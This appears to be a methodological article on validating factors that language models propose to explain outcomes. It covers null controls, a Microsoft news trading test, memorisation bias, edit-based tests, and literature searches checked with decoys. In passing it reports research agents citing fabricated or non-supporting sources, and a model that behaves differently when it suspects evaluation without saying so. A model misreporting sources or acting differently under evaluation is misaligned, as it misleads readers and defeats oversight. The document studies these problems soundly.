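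This is a good result, but ten clean settings out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. It is also cleaner than expected with a 5% threshold. Liu and colleagues don't report how many factors the proposer suggested. If it suggested five for each noise variable, the ten settings would involve 125 tests. About six false factors should then pass, and the chance of none passing would be only 0.2% if the tests were independent. They aren't fully independent, and because COAT can test each link several times, its real error rate may be well below 5%. Without the number of factors tested, readers can't tell whether the procedure is strict or just had few chances to fail.

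COAT's stopping rule further reduces the null run's chances to keep a false factor. COAT stops searching for a variable's factors when a round leaves the kept set unchanged, which on noise will usually happen after the first round. A real run continues for several rounds and tests more candidates. The null run should therefore go through as many rounds as the real one, even when it has found nothing.

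For reviews, generated noise has little advantage over shuffled ratings, which already have the right distribution. It is more useful for data collected over time. In COAT's study of Microsoft's share price, Liu and colleagues averaged each news factor over a rolling window of past days, so values on neighbouring days are nearly the same. Two unrelated series that drift slowly will often appear to move together. If an analyst smooths two unrelated daily series with 20-day averages and compares them over 200 days, a test that treats the days as independent will find an association more than half the time.

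Shuffling the days would hide this error, because the shuffled series no longer drifts and the test's false alarm rate returns to about 5%. A better null outcome is a random series as smooth as the real one. If the method finds factors for that series, its results on the real series need a test that accounts for time.

### A proposer that sees no data

In the last control, the evaluator gives the proposer the same task description and format but no samples, asks it for factors several times, and compares the results with the factors it proposes after reading the reviews. GPT-4o's unexpected factors on the apple benchmark came from a run of this kind.

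On real data, a factor that appears in both lists may still be true. Any model would suggest taste for apples, and taste probably does matter. But the model would have suggested it without reading the reviews, so the suggestion isn't evidence that taste matters. That evidence has to come entirely from the annotations and the test. If the two lists are nearly identical, the samples contributed almost nothing to the proposals, and the evaluator should check whether the prompt shows enough samples and whether the model already knows the dataset. Rewolinski and colleagues mention that models may already know the datasets in their own benchmark, which come from published studies.

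The annotator needs the same check. Given a blank review, or one about a toaster, it should enter 0 for every apple factor. If it tends to enter 1 for taste, it is guessing from what apples are usually like.

Another option is to keep the data and remove the prior knowledge, as Rewolinski and colleagues did for tables by replacing the column names with generic labels. Separately, they swapped the names among the columns but left the values and written descriptions unchanged. In an analysis of where instability enters, swapping the names tended to alter the conclusions more than the other changes did. Part of this effect may be reasonable confusion, because the swapped names contradicted the descriptions.

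In apple reviews, the evaluator can replace "apple" and all variety names with an invented word and run the proposer again. If colour was on the original list but is missing from the new one, the proposer probably drew it from prior knowledge of apples rather than from the reviews.

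## Testing factors on new data and by intervention

Replacing "apple" with an invented word helps show where a factor came from, but the factor may still hold only for the reviews at hand. Held-out reviews don't rule this out, because they come from the same shops and season as the other reviews. For a stricter check, the evaluator can test whether the factor predicts ratings in later reviews or in reviews from somewhere else. The evaluator can also change the factor and see whether the rating changes. Neither check needs a list of true factors, but only changing the factor tests whether it causes the outcome.

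### COAT on Microsoft news

Liu and colleagues tried COAT on Microsoft's share price between 2006 and 2009. Each sample was one trading day, with the closing price and a summary of the company's coverage in the New York Times. The outcome was whether the share price rose over the following week.

COAT kept four factors from the first 200 days: product focus, legal and regulatory issues, market strategy, and innovation and technology focus. Its causal graph marks only the innovation factor as a possible cause of the return. The graph implies that market strategy and the return share a hidden common cause.

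The team then turned each factor into a trading rule for the next 400 days. Every day, they fitted a line to the previous 200 days,

return = α + β × factor

and used that day's factor value to predict the return. If the prediction was positive, the simulated trader bought one unit of stock. If it was negative, the trader sold one unit short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later, and makes money when the price falls. The baseline was a trader who always held one unit.

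The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which compares the gain with the risk taken to get it:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns

The risk-free return was 2%. In the table, the volatility column (the standard deviation) follows from the two columns before it.

| Trading rule | Average return | Sharpe ratio | Implied volatility | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
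| Holding the stock | −3.50 | −2.38 | 1.48 | −3.00 |
| Product focus | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Legal and regulatory | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 1.19 |
| Market strategy | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.38 | 1.51 |
| Innovation and technology | 0.72 | 1.86 | 0.38 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues stress that the innovation factor, the only one of the four that could be a cause, had the highest ratio. It would rank first by chance a quarter of the time.

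The t-statistics match the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years, and 400 trading days is about 1.6 years. The standard error of each Sharpe ratio is therefore about 0.8, which is larger than the gap between the innovation factor and the market strategy. Only the innovation factor exceeds the usual cutoff of 1.96, and it falls below the Bonferroni cutoff of 2.50 for four factors. A rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.70 would need about eight years of trading to reach a t-statistic of 1.96.

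### One stock in a falling market

All four rules beat holding the stock, including the three based on factors that the graph doesn't identify as causes. Beating this baseline therefore can't be a sign of causation.

It may not even mean that the news helped. The first 200 days include June 2007, so the next 400 should include the crash of autumn 2008. After a long fall in the price, α turns negative and the trader tends to sell short regardless of the news. On the published figures, always selling short would have given a Sharpe ratio of (3.50 − 0.02) / 1.48, or 2.35, higher than that of any of the factors.

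The baseline figures also look wrong. A trader who is always long or short one unit gains or loses the same amount each day as someone who holds one unit, except that the sign may differ. The volatilities should therefore be almost equal, but the volatility for holding is nearly four times the others. This could happen if the baseline used returns over about 15 days while the rules used daily returns. On a common scale, holding would have a ratio of about −0.7 and always selling short about 0.6, just below the weakest factor. The factors would then look better against short selling but lose much of their large lead over holding.

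A fairer baseline is the same rule without the factor, where the trader predicts each return from α alone. Any improvement over this baseline has to come from the news or from luck. Running the rule on smooth random series, as in a noise test, would show how much luck can contribute.

Another problem is that β is refitted daily, so the rule can adapt and profit even if innovation news goes with rising prices one year and falling prices the next. To test a claim that innovation news raises the price, the evaluator should keep β fixed after the first 200 days.

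The day counts also overstate the amount of data, because the outcome is a weekly return and 200 days contain only 40 separate weeks. The four rules trade the same stock on the same days, so their results aren't independent confirmations either. A better test would apply the same factors, with the same criteria, to other software companies and other years.

### Models that may remember the period

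Liu and colleagues withheld the 400 evaluation days from COAT, but its language models were trained on text written long after 2009. That text may have included which stories turned out to matter for Microsoft, which could influence the model proposing factors, and what happened to the share price after October 2008, which could influence the model scoring that month's news.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that nobody can establish a model's forecasting skill for a period it has read about, because skill and memory can produce the same forecasts. They found that models recalled exact economic and financial values from before their training cutoff. Telling a model to respect a historical cutoff date did not prevent this recall.

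The danger is smaller for COAT than for a model that forecasts prices directly, since any memory can affect the results only through the choice of factors and the annotated values of −1, 0 and 1. But even a small effect could change the ranking of COAT's four factors, because the gaps between their successive Sharpe ratios are only 0.24, 0.26 and 0.66. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares trading signals from models with and without training text from after the test dates. The later text raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.37 to 3.52 for one model, from 3.20 to 3.65 for another, and from 0.86 to 1.46 for a third. A fourth didn't show this pattern.

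*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests for memory by asking a model to recall how a company's stock moved around a given date, without showing it any news. The answers predicted returns when the model gave a direction, and had almost no predictive value when it abstained. If a news signal also works better where recall is strong, memory is probably inflating its performance. An evaluator could ask COAT's annotator the same question for each trading day, then compare the factor's performance on days the annotator recalls and days it doesn't.

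The safest new data come from after the training cutoff of both the proposer and the annotator. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found in *ChatMacro* that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts were comparable to existing benchmarks when prompts simulated a past date, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale. An evaluator can therefore freeze the factors and criteria now and test them on data that don't exist yet. An evaluator who can't wait can use a model whose training text stops before the test period, such as those in *DatedGPT*.

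### Why prediction doesn't establish a cause

A factor can predict the outcome in new data for years without causing it. In the earlier example of the farm shop and the supermarket, packaging had no effect on ratings, but 75% of the reviews that praise it come from the farm shop, compared with 33% of the others. Because the farm shop's ratings are one star higher, reviews that praise the packaging average 0.42 stars more than those that don't. This difference will appear in new data as long as the shops stay the same, but the supermarket would not raise its ratings by improving its packaging.

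New data can reveal this kind of factor if they lack the pattern that produced it. The association disappears in reviews from the supermarket alone. The evaluator should therefore look for data that differ in whatever might produce the association, such as the shop, the season or the type of customer. This doesn't help when the pattern is the same everywhere. Juicy apples may taste better in every shop, so juiciness would predict ratings in all of them even if customers cared only about taste.

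Effects of an outcome can help predict it, just as causes can. In COAT's apple graph, market potential depends on the score, so it will predict the score well in any later sample, but raising it would not change the score. COAT searches for the Markov blanket, which includes such effects. If the search succeeds, the factors should therefore predict the score well, but this doesn't show which of them are causes.

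A true cause can also fail a test on new data. If every apple in the winter sample has been in cold storage and none has much aroma, aroma can't predict the winter ratings. Before rejecting a factor, the evaluator should check that it varies in the new data.

### Changing the factor

To find out whether packaging affects ratings, the supermarket can pack a random half of its orders in better boxes and compare the ratings of the two groups. Because the assignment is random, the groups differ only in their boxes and by chance. Experiments on customers take time and money, and Liu and colleagues leave interventions to future work.

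Intervention is much easier when the outcome is a model's own behaviour. The evaluator edits the input so that only the factor changes, runs the model again, and compares the outputs. This comparison is harder with people, such as customers tasting apples, because their first experience can affect their second.

The result applies only to the model. Suppose an evaluator deletes the praise for aroma from a review, asks a language model to guess the rating, and gets a lower number. This shows that the model associates aroma with high ratings, but it provides no evidence about whether aroma influenced the customer's rating.

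### Shortcuts in text classifiers

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used edits to find out which surface patterns text classifiers rely on. Their main task gives a classifier two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, a word such as "never" is more common in contradictions, so a classifier can often guess the label without comparing the sentences. The procedure has four steps:

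1. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and suggests patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so nobody has to annotate anything.
2. A significance test checks each pattern's association with each label, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Patterns that pass must pass again on held-out examples.
3. GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second model judges the label without being told what it should be.
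4. The classifier processes both versions. If its probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average, with p below 0.01, the pattern counts as one that the classifier uses.

GPT-4o suggested 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, and statistical testing and ranking reduced those to ten. The edits confirmed nine of the ten for the classifier BERT and six for the classifier RoBERTa. Each classifier's confirmed patterns were the same in all three training runs. The largest effect was for sentence pairs that shared more than two words, where removing the overlap lowered the probability of "follows" by 15 points.

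RoBERTa learned from the same data as BERT but didn't rely on three of the patterns that BERT used. So even a well-established association in the data isn't enough to explain a model's behaviour.

The pattern with the strongest association failed the test for both classifiers. It requires a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, and the odds of a contradiction are ten times higher when it is present. Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses a pattern. But the average fall was 7.4 points on only 27 pairs of texts, while negation in the second sentence passed with a fall of 7.9 points on 421 pairs. They acknowledge the low statistical power but consider the result consistent with the classifiers not using the pattern. However, 27 pairs are too few to tell, because an effect of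 the observed size would need about 120 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing at the 1% threshold.

In a separate test on film reviews, none of the five patterns on one dataset or the eight on another passed. These patterns were words such as "terrible" and "superb", and Ravuru and Srivastava expected the result because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. Each edit had to keep a negative review negative, which left other negative wording for the classifier to use, so the result doesn't show that the classifier ignores the tested words.

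That rule suits a search for shortcuts but not a test of whether a factor explains the outcome. If a model gives an apple review a high score because it praises the aroma, removing that praise should lower the score. Adding praise for the taste to compensate would hide the effect.

### Edits that change too much or too little

A person checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern. These are good rates, but the audit didn't measure what else the edits had changed.

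One published edit removes four patterns at once. The original pair of sentences says that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, then that neither may, because "no one knows this construction style". The edit deletes "all" from the first sentence and changes the second to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". Any change in the classifier's answer can be attributed only to the four patterns together, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat the measured effect as an upper limit for each one.

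The edit also changes too little, because "cannot" is still a negation. The code accepts it because its list of negative words includes "can't" but not "cannot". The edit therefore works only if the factor is the use of the listed words, rather than negation itself.

Removing patterns one at a time can change which ones pass the test. On a dataset of online comments, all ten patterns passed for BERT when the edits removed them together. When each edit removed one pattern and preserved the others, interjections no longer passed (p = 0.068).

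An evaluator can measure side effects with a placebo edit, which rewrites a similar amount of text but leaves the factor in place. The effect of the factor is then

effect = change after removing the factor − change after the placebo edit

It also helps to add the factor to texts that lack it. If removing praise for aroma lowers the model's score and adding it raises the score, the changes are less likely to be a side effect of clumsy rewriting.

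### Explaining a language model's odd answers

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used edits to investigate unexpected behaviour by language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and misdescribed the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters a and b, with nothing else changed, reduced this to 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, also triggered the error, while multiplier and offset suppressed it. Testing several versions of the same change makes it less likely that one odd word produced the result.

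The team automated this process. A target model answers each prompt 30 times, and an investigator model picks an unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edits. After each edit, the target model answers another 30 times. A separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs, using a yes-or-no question that stays fixed throughout the investigation. The process costs about $1 to $2 per behaviour.

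An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves by 15 or less. The team leaves out changes in between. This is sensible with 30 responses per prompt, because two identical prompts with a true rate of 50% can differ by about 25 points by chance. However, the method misses moderate causes. Detecting a 20-point change reliably would take about 90 responses per prompt.

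Two filters remove faulty edits. The first removes edits that change several things at once. The second has an agent repeat each edit from a written description and removes those whose effect doesn't reproduce. Each filter removed about 10% of the cases, so even careful automated edits fail fairly often.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model can guess causes from a description alone. They took four odd behaviours from an earlier paper that three of them had co-written. That paper had explained each behaviour using an interpretability tool, which reads a model's internal activity. For each behaviour, they gave two older Claude models a description that left out the cause, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses. The reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts for every behaviour and both models, and usually in all ten.

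There were only four cases, and the researchers who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, so they may have unintentionally included hints. The reported causes may also be incomplete. Still, the result suggests a language model can easily produce a plausible cause, so plausibility is weak evidence for a proposed factor. Even when the right cause is among the first three guesses, the other two may be wrong.

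Choosing between candidates is harder. The team gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. When comparing an edit that changed the behaviour with one that didn't, it ranked the two correctly about 81% of the time (chance is 50%). Three interpretability tools didn't improve on this.

In one of the harder cases, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", which was also the default value for an unrelated tool in the prompt. When the researchers changed that default, Gemma stopped choosing the channel. The obvious explanation, that Gemma picked xqc because he is a famous streamer, is therefore misleading.

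### Outcomes that nobody can rerun

Nobody can repeat 2008 with different news about Microsoft. With the brain scans, intervention is impossible for a more basic reason. The tumour causes the contrast enhancement, so altering the enhancement wouldn't change which tumour the patient has, though the enhancement can still help with diagnosis. Before planning an intervention, the evaluator needs to decide whether "explains the outcome" means causing it or helping to recognise it.

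Some model behaviour is also hard to test. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that behaves differently because it suspects it is being evaluated but never mentions this. Any edit that makes the prompt look less like an evaluation also changes its content, so comparing the two prompts can't isolate the effect of the suspicion.

Sometimes an event changes the factor for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If a strike at a supplier forces the supermarket to use plain boxes for a month, the evaluator can compare ratings before and during the strike, using another shop's ratings to account for seasonal changes. The comparison fails if the strike also delayed deliveries.

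Proposed factors can also be checked against the result of an earlier randomized experiment. Liu and colleagues used data from two marketing trials that had measured the effect of a message on customers through random assignment. In one, a mailing raised visits to a website by 6.09 percentage points. The team worked with a version of the data in which new customers differed from others both in how often they got the mailing and in how often they visited, which distorts a simple comparison. A version of COAT read synthetic social-media posts by the customers and proposed factors to adjust for. With three language models, the adjusted estimates were 4.79, 5.70 and 5.92 points. When the models chose the factors by reasoning alone, the estimates were 3.70, 4.31 and 0.18 points.

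This is better evidence than a trading simulation because the target comes from a real intervention, but it supports the factors as a set, not each one separately. The COAT graph that Liu and colleagues show doesn't include the real source of the distortion, which was whether the customer was new. COAT adjusted for related factors such as shopping frequency and spending, and still came close to the right answer.

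## Searching the published literature for support

When an evaluator can't run an experiment to test a factor, other researchers may already have studied it. A literature search takes little effort and needs no new data, but a search with loose rules will find support for almost anything. Liu and colleagues relied on literature searches in two of COAT's case studies, where no list of true factors existed.

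### Brain tumours and El Niño

COAT kept contrast enhancement and mass effect as factors for the 60 brain scans. Liu and colleagues searched the medical literature for keywords from the factor descriptions and found four papers, dated 2014 to 2022, that they judged consistent with the two factors. They conclude that COAT gives experts a reasonable starting point.

Papers about these tumours in general can't show that the annotator saw the factor in these 60 images. For example, enhancement is visible only on scans taken after the dye injection. Many slow-growing gliomas hardly brighten even then, so whether patchy enhancement identifies a glioma depends on which gliomas the dataset contains.

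The second case concerned El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. The outcome was the future change in monthly sea surface temperature in part of the eastern Pacific. The proposer wrote code to extract each factor from a historical climate dataset by averaging over a rectangle on the map. COAT found 13 factors, and Liu and colleagues compared four of them with published work. They reported that sea-level pressure, momentum flux and cloud cover matched existing knowledge. They found insufficient research on the fourth, soil temperature on the South American coast, and called it a possible novel hypothesis. They didn't comment on the literature for the other nine.

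Some of these comparisons are loose. The momentum flux factor is the "v-component", which in weather data normally means the north–south part of the wind's drag on the surface, but Liu and colleagues describe it as the vertical movement of air and match it to research on rising air, which is a different quantity. For cloud cover, part of the evidence is a correlation with El Niño events. Warm water also produces clouds, so this correlation could exist even if clouds had no effect on later sea temperatures. The rectangle for the soil factor spans 80° to 60° west, which includes the Andes and much of the western Amazon. A search for research on coastal soil would miss studies of most of that area.

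### A check that no factor can fail

In these two cases, a factor counted as confirmed if papers supported it and as possibly novel if none did, so neither result counted against it. If COAT had proposed 13 false climate factors, the same rules would have sorted them into confirmed and possibly novel ones.

Liu and colleagues word the soil claim cautiously and ask for further investigation, which is reasonable for a hypothesis. But the lack of research is not evidence for the claim. At best, it leaves the factor as likely as it was before the search, and often it should make the factor less likely.

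How much a search result should change an evaluator's belief depends on how often the search finds support for true factors and how often it finds support for false ones. Let b be the belief before the search, t the support rate for true factors and f the support rate for false factors. Then

belief after finding support = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

The table starts from a belief of 50% and assumes that the search finds support for 90% of true factors.

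| Support rate for false factors | Belief after finding support | Belief after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56% | 25% |
| 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

When the search also supports 70% of false factors, finding support raises the probability that a factor is true only from 50% to 56%. Finding no support lowers it to 25%, which is a much bigger change and the opposite of what the label "possibly novel" suggests.

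The last column applies only to factors that researchers would probably have studied. If nobody has examined soil temperature in that region, the search will find nothing whether or not the factor is spurious, so the evaluator has no reason to change their belief. The evaluator therefore has to distinguish relations that researchers tested and did not find from those they never tested.

### How easily false factors find support

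Cancer research gives an idea of how often published studies can support false factors. In *Is everything we eat associated with cancer?*, Schoenfeld and Ioannidis picked 50 common ingredients from random cookbook recipes and found studies of cancer risk for 40 of them. Of the 264 assessments in those studies, 103 concluded that the ingredient raised the risk and 88 that it lowered it, so 72% reported some association. The statistical evidence was weak or not significant for 75% of the risk estimates.

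Some foods may really affect cancer risk, so the 72% doesn't count only false factors, but it roughly indicates how a loose search would perform. Stating the direction in advance nearly halves the rate, to 39% for raised risk and 33% for lowered risk. But accepting a factor because one paper supports it would undo most of that gain. The 40 ingredients averaged 6.6 assessments each. If the conclusions were spread evenly, an ingredient with seven assessments would have a 97% chance of at least one reporting raised risk and a 94% chance of at least one reporting lowered risk. Real conclusions probably cluster by ingredient, which would lower both figures, but many ingredients would still have support in both directions.

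Counting papers that merely mention both terms is worse. De Magalhães's *Every gene can (and possibly will) be associated with cancer* (2021) found that of the 17,371 human genes with at least one paper in the medical database PubMed, 15,233 (87.7%) had a paper that also mentioned cancer. Cosmos' *how are genes linked to cancer* adds that only three of the 4,186 genes with more than 100 publications had no paper that mentioned cancer.

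According to *Use of Publication Dynamics to Distinguish Cancer Genes and Bystander Genes*, the dominant view is that a few hundred genes drive cancer and the rest are bystanders. If there are 500 driver genes and papers link all of them to cancer, 87% of the bystanders also have a paper that mentions cancer. Finding such a paper would raise the estimated probability that a gene drives cancer from 50% to only 53%.

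Publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more often than negative ones, also raises the rate. Suppose ten teams test a useless factor with a 5% threshold. There is a 40% chance that at least one finds a significant association, and a 22% chance that at least one finds it in the direction the evaluator specified. If the other teams don't publish their results, the search finds one supporting paper and no contrary ones. Selective reporting also happens within papers. Schoenfeld and Ioannidis found that significant results were more likely than nonsignificant ones to appear in the abstract, so an evaluator who reads only abstracts will miss some contrary evidence.

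### Fixing the claim and the rules before searching

A search can reject a factor only if the evaluator decides beforehand what would count against it.

1. Write the claim as one sentence with the factor, the outcome, the direction and the population. "Contrast enhancement is relevant to brain tumours" is too vague to fail. "In adults' MRI scans, meningiomas brighten more evenly than gliomas after an injected dye" could turn out to be wrong.
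2. Choose the databases, search terms, date range and number of results to read. The terms should be neutral. "Glioma meningioma enhancement pattern" can find papers on either side, while "patchy enhancement in glioma" mostly finds papers that agree with the claim.
3. Have someone who doesn't know which claims come from the proposer read the full text and grade every source. Record the passage behind each grade.
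4. Apply a decision rule that was written before the search.

| Grade | What the source reports |
|---|---|
| Supports | It measured the relation and found it in the stated direction |
| Contradicts | It measured the relation and found the opposite direction |
| Null | It found no relation, with enough data to detect one of a useful size |
| Inconclusive | It measured the relation with too little data to tell |
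| Mentions only | It uses both terms but never tests how they are related |

One possible rule is to call a factor supported if at least two independent studies support it and supporting studies outnumber null and contrary ones by two to one. The factor is contradicted if null and contrary studies outnumber supporting ones by the same ratio, unstudied if fewer than two studies measured the relation with enough data, and disputed otherwise. Fixing these thresholds in advance matters more than their exact values.

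Two papers on the same patients should count as one study, and a review adds no evidence beyond the studies it cites. Otherwise, one early result can look like several independent confirmations. Large studies that report every factor they tested deserve extra weight because they include null results as well as positive ones.

Under these rules, the cloud-cover correlation would not support the claim that clouds change later sea temperatures. The papers on vertical air movement would not count as support for the north–south wind factor at all. Soil temperature would be labelled "unstudied", which is more accurate than "novel" because a search can miss existing work. Schoenfeld and Ioannidis found no cancer studies for ten of their ingredients, including ginger and almonds, but FoodNavigator-USA's *Are all foods linked to cancer?* (2012) quotes them as saying their searches "were not exhaustive".

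### Using decoys to measure the support rate

An evaluator can estimate how often the search supports false factors by including claims known to be false, mixed with the proposed factors so that the grader can't tell them apart. Suppose the search finds support for 12 of 40 such decoys, an estimated rate of 30%. If it also supports 90% of true factors, then finding support for a factor raises the probability that it is true from 50% to 75%. With 40 decoys, the 95% confidence interval for the false-support rate is 17% to 47%, which puts that probability between 66% and 84%.

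A decoy for a literature search has to be something researchers discuss, so an invented remark about a sticker on an apple won't work. One option is to reverse the direction of each real claim, for example "gliomas brighten more evenly than meningiomas". The keywords stay the same, and a claim and its reverse can't both be true of the same population. If the search supports both, its support for either is very weak evidence. However, reversed claims probably understate how often the search supports false factors, because a proposer's false factors tend to follow popular belief and their reverses go against it.

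A harder decoy is a popular claim that later experiments refuted. Early studies linked a diet rich in beta-carotene to less lung cancer, but large trials in the 1990s found that beta-carotene supplements raised the risk among smokers. An evaluator can search for support for the claim "beta-carotene supplements protect smokers from lung cancer" using only papers published before the trials. If the result is "supported", the search has accepted a false factor that most experts found plausible at the time.

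The rate for true factors needs to be measured the same way, using claims that experiments have already established. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) used a similar control for a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, planting 34 items known to be contaminated to check whether the detector found them. It found all 34 and raised no false alarms. With 34 items, the true detection rate could still be as low as 92%, but that is precise enough for most purposes.

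### The proposer has read the same papers

A language model is trained on scientific papers, textbooks and encyclopedias. When it proposes a factor and a search then finds papers that support it, the proposal and the papers may come from the same source. The four brain-tumour papers came out by 2022, before OpenAI released the vision model that proposed the factors, and the model could have learned about both signs from any radiology textbook.

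In an early account of this problem, *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjecture that when language models answer causal questions correctly, it is because their training text contained the answers. A model would have learned that temperature falls with altitude from a source such as Wikipedia, not by measuring both in many places. Text also contains false claims, and a model can repeat those just as easily.

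Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) later tested recall directly in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*. They gave a model the name of a published causal graph and its list of variables, and asked for the links. The model recovered every link without an error (an F1 of 1.00) for three small, well-known graphs. F1 was between 0.36 and 0.49 for three larger ones, and zero for each of four graphs published after the training data ended.

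The same study tested a method that builds a graph from a language model's answers. The method's F1 was 0.93 on Asia, a lung-disease graph that has circulated for decades, and 0.54 on a recent Alzheimer's graph of similar size. Some of that gap may come from the difficulty of the task rather than from the model having memorized Asia, because the five experts who drew the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially. The final version kept any link that at least two of them had drawn.

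The zero recall scores are also odd, because a model with general medical knowledge should guess at least a few links correctly, as the 0.54 suggests. The model may have declined to answer or worded its answers in a form the scoring rejected. A model can therefore have learned a relation without being able to reproduce the graph that contains it.

Other results are mixed. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-5-nano reproduced the Asia graph almost perfectly but showed little or no recall of other graphs. *DMCD* (2026) describes two probes that are easy to copy. In one, the model tries to complete a distinctive sentence from a benchmark's paper. In the other, it tries to identify the paper from the dataset's variable descriptions. These probes and further tests found no evidence that memorised graphs explained DMCD's performance. But a model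 that fails both probes can still have learned from thousands of other texts that meningiomas brighten evenly.

The most useful probe for a proposed factor is a version of the no-data control: asking the model, without showing it the data, what published research reports about the outcome. If the model names the factor, it may have drawn it from the literature in the first place, so a literature match is not evidence that it found the factor in the data.

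A match can still be evidence that the factor is true in general, since the papers may rest on good measurements. But it is a mistake to count the proposal and the papers as two independent sources, because the model may have been trained on the same literature. This overlap also raises the support rate for false factors. When a model proposes a false factor, it tends to be a plausible and much-discussed one, so a search will find papers that support it.

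### Papers that appeared after training

Counting only papers that appeared after the proposer's training cutoff reduces the overlap. Srivastava and colleagues recommend this for building benchmarks. They suggest finding recent studies that contain a causal graph, checking that all of a study's material came out after the cutoff, and testing the model on data from the study or data generated from its graph.

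A model can't have recalled a paper published after its training cutoff, but it may have learned the idea behind the paper from earlier sources. For example, a 2026 paper on contrast enhancement in meningioma would mostly restate what radiologists have known for decades. The evaluator should also look for earlier preprints, conference talks and press coverage, because any of these could have put the result into the training text.

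Later papers are most informative when the relation is absent from the earlier literature. If COAT proposed soil temperature from the climate data alone, and a team unaware of COAT later found the same link in other data, that would be strong support. Such cases are rare, and a new topic may go unstudied for years. The evaluator can record the claim, the date and the search terms, then repeat the search every year. Using an older model as the proposer shortens the wait but produces weaker proposals.

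### Searches by language-model agents

An evaluator with 30 factors and 40 decoys may want an agent to do the reading. Fabricated references used to be the main worry. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Agents that search databases do much better. In Jeong's tests, only 0.7% of 4,863 citations did not lead to a real record. However, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that commercial models and research agents fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they gave.

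The more common error now is citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim, which checking that the reference exists would not catch. Jeong found this error in 15.9% of the citations that led to a real record, or 10.6% when a model from another family judged them. One agent gave a roughly correct figure for a COVID-19 vaccine's effectiveness but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines. *BizSage* (2026) reports that about 40% of the valid citations from another research agent, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields.

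Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported only 39–77% of the claims. These figures may be somewhat too low, because the scoring applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, including some the model may not have meant to attribute to that source.

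More searching made the citations less accurate. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed on topic throughout, so a reader skimming the titles would not have noticed the decline. Giving an agent one claim at a time, with a fixed number of papers to grade, is safer than asking for a long report on all the factors.

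These errors weaken even a good search. Suppose the literature supports 90% of true factors and 10% of false ones, but the agent also reports support for 30% of the factors that have none. It then reports support for 93% of true factors and 37% of false ones. If half the factors are true, the probability that a supported factor is true falls from 90% to 72%. The 30% can't be read directly from published error rates, which are the share of an agent's citations that are bad, not the share of unsupported claims for which it produces a citation. Running the decoys through the same agent measures how often it reports support for false factors, whether the support comes from the literature or from the agent's errors.

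Agents also need evidence before they call a factor novel. In Jeong's study, a model that used the source papers' framing to judge whether research questions were still open never labelled one as answered or unknown. When it had to base its judgement on later papers it retrieved, it changed the status of 56.5% of a sample of 200 questions. A model asked whether anyone has studied soil temperature and El Niño would probably also call the factor novel by default if it didn't have to search.

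A person should still open every source that an agent grades as supporting or contradicting a factor and find the relevant passage. For COAT's two tumour factors, that would have meant reading four papers.

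## Asking experts to interpret and judge the factors

Experts can also judge the factors directly. They can usually tell whether a factor is well defined, measurable from the samples, plausible, and new to the field. But nobody can tell from a factor's name whether it explains the outcome in a particular dataset. An apple grower may know that aroma matters to most customers, but not whether it affected these 200 ratings.

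### Reading the criteria

It's best for an expert to start with the scoring criteria. In COAT's study of Microsoft's share price, one factor was "legal and regulatory issues". A text scores 0 if it doesn't mention such issues, and −1 if it doesn't discuss them but focuses on other topics. A story about a new product fits both descriptions, so the annotator has to guess. The criteria for product focus have the same flaw.

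The criteria also tie the factors to one another. A story about a lawsuit with no direct link to market strategy scores 1 on legal issues and, by definition, −1 on market strategy. A story about product details scores 1 on product focus and −1 on market strategy, so these factors would be correlated in almost any collection of news. Liu and colleagues found it interesting that COAT's graph shows product focus and legal issues as potential causes of market strategy, but the wording of the criteria could have produced those links. Anyone can notice this by reading the four definitions side by side.

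### Interpretation by the method's own authors

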